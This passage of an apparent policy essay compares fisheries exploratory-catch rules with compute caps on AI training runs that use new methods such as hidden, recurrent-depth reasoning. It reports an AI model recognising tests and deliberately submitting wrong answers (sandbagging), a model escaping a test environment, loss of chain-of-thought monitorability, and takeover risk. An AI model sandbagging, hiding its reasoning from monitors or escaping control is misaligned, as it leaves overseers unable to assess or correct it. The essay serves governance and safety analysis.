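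A fishing company can argue that it needs a higher catch limit to collect more precise data. An AI developer can make a stronger version of this argument, because some questions about large models may be impossible to answer until someone trains one. Developers could then use the same rule that keeps the first training run small to justify a very large one later. A compute cap therefore needs a second limit that does not depend on how much data is wanted, much as CCAMLR limits catches in research blocks to about 4% of the estimated stock.

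### How fast training could grow

Going from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP means multiplying compute by 1,000. If each review allows growth by a factor g, the number of reviews is

k = 3 / log₁₀ g

rounded up to a whole number. Tenfold steps take three reviews and threefold steps take seven, since six would reach only 7.3 × 10²⁵.

Fisheries bodies review annually because they meet once a year, but AI regulators could work faster. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, work inside the company for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table uses two assumed review lengths, a year and four months.

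| Growth allowed at each review | Reviews | Time with annual reviews | Time with four-month reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in CCAMLR's research blocks | 38 | 38 years | Nearly 13 years |
| Threefold | 7 | 7 years | 28 months |
| Tenfold | 3 | 3 years | 1 year |

These times overstate how long the method would stay weak. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²³ FLOP seven years from now would match a run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, even if the regulator never raised the cap. A developer that also tripled its compute every year would pass the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP in the fourth year.

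Progress has also become less steady. OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, so what used to be a year's progress now takes about seven weeks. The steep part of the trend covers less than a year at one company, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. But it adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models, which could speed up progress further.

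Anthropic has accelerated too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to METR, the non-profit that assesses AI capabilities and for which Cotra and Denain write. A third METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

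A review on a fixed date therefore makes little sense for AI. OpenAI's models changed little in a year under the old trend, but an annual review would miss most of the changes under the new one. It would be better to require a review whenever compute has tripled or log-perplexity has fallen by a set amount, whichever comes first.

### Whether small runs predict large ones

Small runs do predict one property of large ones, the model's prediction error, fairly well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the scaling laws, under which this error falls reliably as developers add compute and data. A developer can fit a curve to several small runs and roughly forecast the error of a bigger one. The five sizes in the example would give the regulator such a curve for the new method.

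A regulator can't tell from a forecast of prediction error what a model will be able to do. In OpenAI's essay, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki lists the error values at which new abilities appeared. At about 0.99 on the company's current dataset, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and at 0.91 GPT-4 could reason productively in a chain of thought. Models below 0.8 became very capable in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

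This is a company's own account, and it includes no test of whether better measurements could have given some warning. Some abilities may seem to appear abruptly only because testers record just complete successes. Suppose breaking into a network takes 50 steps, and a model has the same chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. If that chance is 90%, the model completes the attack 0.5% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. An evaluator who scored each step would see steady improvement, while one who counted only completed attacks would see almost nothing at first and then a dangerous ability. The data collection plan should therefore include scores for each step, although this can't help with an ability that nobody thought to test.

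Equal falls in log-perplexity may also differ in importance. OpenAI does not know the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach on its dataset. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23% of the avoidable error if that floor is 0.50, but 38% if it is 0.60.

Fisheries scientists have an easier task because they study the same stock from year to year, but they often can't tell how it will respond to heavy fishing until that happens. A model trained with ten times the compute is a different model, and tests of the smaller one may reveal nothing about what the larger one can do. Increasing compute in threefold rather than tenfold steps makes a large surprise less likely but doesn't rule one out.

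### Whether the harm is gradual and reversible

A lightly fished stock usually replaces the fish it loses, so managers who find that they allowed too much fishing can lower the limit and wait for the stock to recover. The harm from AI training, however, isn't proportional to the compute it uses. Hundreds of runs may do no harm, and then one may produce a model that can break into other companies' systems.

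Developers have an advantage over fisheries managers because they can delete a bad model in minutes, whereas orange roughy need decades to recover. But deletion works only while the developer controls every copy. If someone steals the model, or it copies itself elsewhere, a lower cap on the next run won't help. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that models can get out of a test environment before anyone stops them. A developer can't delete knowledge of a method, either. Once it has shown that hidden reasoning works well, its competitors can try it too.

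Scher and colleagues separate disasters that humanity could probably survive, such as wars or economic upheaval, from AI that permanently takes power away from people. The FAO review on precaution recommends cautious development, such as that of a new fishery, only where at least partial recovery is highly likely. By that standard, the exploratory-fishery rules suit training runs whose worst plausible result the developer can contain. Runs that might produce an uncontainable model are closer to trawling over deep-sea coral, for which the UN General Assembly calls for an assessment before trawling begins.

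### What counts as a new method

Training methods often differ by degree, whereas an inspector can see whether a vessel has switched from trawls to longlines. OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, which passes information from a later layer of the model back to an earlier one, so some layers run more than once before the model writes anything. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. In an independent test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing any notes were 8.6 times those of the next best model.

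It is debatable whether this makes recurrent depth a new method. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times. Its depth, the number of layers the information passes through, is 2 + (2 × 3) = 8. A developer could get the same depth with eight ordinary layers, which few people would call a new method. Pachocki defended Astra similarly, saying its depth was "within a factor of two" of GPT-4's.

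Ordinary models also make the line hard to draw. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) collects evidence that their hidden states often carry a decisive part of the computation before it appears in the written notes. If so, the developer in the example is extending something that existing models already do.

A definition based on a model's design would therefore cover some harmless loops and miss some very deep conventional models. It would be better to count a method as new if the monitors that developers rely on catch clearly less misbehaviour in models trained with it. Astra might well qualify, whatever its depth. The regulator could apply this test only after somebody had trained a small model with the method, but the developer's early experiments would usually supply one.

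The regulator would also have to depart from CCAMLR's rules on scale. Under those rules, a fleet that catches ten times as much of a familiar species doesn't start a new fishery, but established fisheries usually have catch limits too. Established AI methods have no such limit, so a regulator that wanted to control scale would have to treat a training run as new if it used, say, more than three times the compute of any run that scientists had reviewed.

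Compute is an incomplete measure of scale. Caputo argues that laws with compute thresholds are based on the assumption that pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, is the main source of progress. Developers can also improve a model after pretraining by training it to reason, or by giving it more computing time when people use it. The EU counts "cumulative compute" for training, but Caputo thinks this wording would have to be read quite broadly to cover reasoning models.

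He wrote when pretraining seemed to be reaching its limits, but OpenAI's figures suggest it has since sped up. His criticism of the thresholds doesn't depend on that forecast. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity does reflect improvements in algorithms, which a compute count doesn't capture. For this reason, a METR researcher whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers perplexity much better than compute alone.

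In the worked case, the cap should cover reinforcement learning and any other later training. Evaluators should test the finished model with its tools and plenty of computing time, and the approval should lapse if the developer then trains the model substantially further. Finke considers a more direct approach, in which states would restrict what a system can do, such as copying itself without help, regardless of the compute used. He points out that nobody can yet define ability levels that developers couldn't game.

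### Whether the tests can be trusted

CCAMLR's observers sailed on the Insung vessels but didn't expose the false catch data. Evaluators stationed at an AI company would face similar problems, because the company controls most of what they see and has money at stake.

What evaluators can learn and publish depends heavily on the terms of their access. Mowshowitz writes that Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access as employees, but that the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026 fall short. Apollo can't publish information from talks with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

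METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions on risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing the details would help others go faster. That is a sensible reason to withhold them from competitors, but not from a regulator. CCAMLR's scientists faced the same issue when the American convener of the crab workshop wanted to keep haul positions confidential. An AI regulator should receive the full data and publish a summary, and the ban for missing data should apply to anything the developer withholds from the regulator.

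Evaluators also need the developer's staff to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company told him it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals may make employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

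An AI model may distort the results by behaving differently when it recognises a test, a problem that fisheries scientists don't have when they survey toothfish. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic translated the hidden states of its model Claude Opus 4.6 into text. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations suggested that the model recognised a test more than 5% of the time, but its written notes hardly ever mentioned this. Another model worked out all ten correct answers to a question, then submitted only five answers, two of which it had deliberately changed to wrong ones.

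With the method in the worked case, evaluators would have no notes to check, so they would depend on probes and translations. Anthropic trained its translator to produce text from which a second program could reconstruct the hidden state. This rewards descriptions that preserve information, but it doesn't guarantee that they mean what they seem to mean. One of the claims Apollo is assessing at OpenAI is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. For a model with hidden reasoning, the exploratory phase would mainly have to establish that claim.

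### Whether anyone can verify the runs

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of expensive chips. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police locate the chips through supply-chain records, power use and whistleblowers. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to determine whether they were training a new model or running an existing one, until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do this on the chip.

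Small training runs are much easier to hide than large ones. The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could complete the developer's first run of 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks, but would need nearly 200 years for a run of 10²⁶. Verification would therefore be weakest when a developer is first trying out a method and strongest at the sizes that worry people most, which is tolerable if the early runs are harmless.

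Checking the training method is harder than checking the amount of compute. Nobody can tell from a data centre's electricity use whether a model reasons in text or in hidden states. Inspectors would have to read the code and confirm that the chips were running it. Developers would worry about leaks, and their governments might too if the inspectors came from a rival state.

### The case for exploratory rules

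The rules let a regulator act before it knows how dangerous a method is. Scientists can set the first cap knowing only how many models they want to test. The developer has to produce the evidence, and the next run doesn't start unless it does and the reviewers agree. Most other work can continue, because the rules apply only to new methods and unusually large runs.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives a further reason to start with imperfect rules, arguing that some questions about AI risk may have no well-grounded answers until dangerous systems exist, and that mature risk management could take decades. He wants companies to adopt rough safety practices early and revise them often. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, but his argument doesn't favour either company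 in particular. Pachocki's proposal is even closer to the fisheries model. He wants developers to agree not to cross a set limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought.

The main weakness of this case is that it assumes the data will arrive and will be informative at the next scale of training. Subarea 48.6 still has no reliable stock assessment after nearly three decades under such rules. AI regulators could likewise collect reports for years without learning whether hidden reasoning is safe. The rules would still have limited harm in the meantime, provided the cap had stayed the same.

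### The case that they are too slow

Seven years is a long time in AI, and a cap that delays dangerous abilities also delays useful ones, such as those of the OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematical problems. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, warn that strict precautionary rules could push AI development to countries with less oversight. They add that the precautionary principle gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. They want governments to build expertise, collect information and protect whistleblowers now, so that they can regulate quickly if necessary.

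The objection about guidance is fair against precaution in general but weaker against the exploratory rules, which specify what the developer must report and what happens if it doesn't. The objection about time is also much weaker if reviews are frequent, since seven threefold steps would take 28 months if each review took four months. During that time, the developer could keep training models that reason in text, so the public would lose only the extra benefit of hidden reasoning.

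That benefit may be small at first. Astral Codex Ten reports an AI model's estimate that doubling a model's depth with loops would gain 0.03 of a model generation, compared with 0.25 for adding real layers. An AI's guess is weak evidence, and a model with no written notes might gain far more.

Competition between countries is a harder objection to answer. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A country that applied annual reviews on its own could lose its lead before the second review. It could reasonably start with notification, data duties and resident evaluators, which cause little delay, but binding compute caps would probably need an agreement with its main rivals.

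### The case that they are too permissive

Other critics would say that no cap makes it safe to experiment with a technology that might escape control. If a single run can do irreversible harm, a regulator that allows one run after another will eventually allow one that does. Each safe result will make the next step look safer, although it is weak evidence about abilities that have yet to appear. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of human extinction is already unacceptable, and many experts put the risk at around that level.

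Some researchers would rule out this method altogether. In a joint letter, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed wrote that companies relying on monitorability for safety "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability". Hashim reports that some people think no company should take any such step, because a firm norm is easier to defend than a limit that companies can stretch.

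A complete ban would also hinder safety research. Scientists need models with hidden reasoning to learn how to read it, and the experiments with probes depend on such models. Small contained runs can supply them without giving any company a commercial reason to rely on the method. The norm would then apply to large runs and commercial use but allow small research runs, though companies would try to move that boundary.

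The regulator could also set an absolute ceiling on training compute that can't be raised to gather more data. The regulator would set it below the size at which reviewers stop being confident that they could contain the model, and would keep it there until monitors had passed agreed tests. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues suggest would stop the developer at 9 × 10²³ FLOP, after two threefold increases. Many companies have trained larger models than that without a catastrophe, but most of those models either couldn't reason for long or reasoned in notes that people could read. For a method that produces no such notes, setting the ceiling too low is safer than setting it too high, because the regulator can raise it later but can't recall a model that has escaped.
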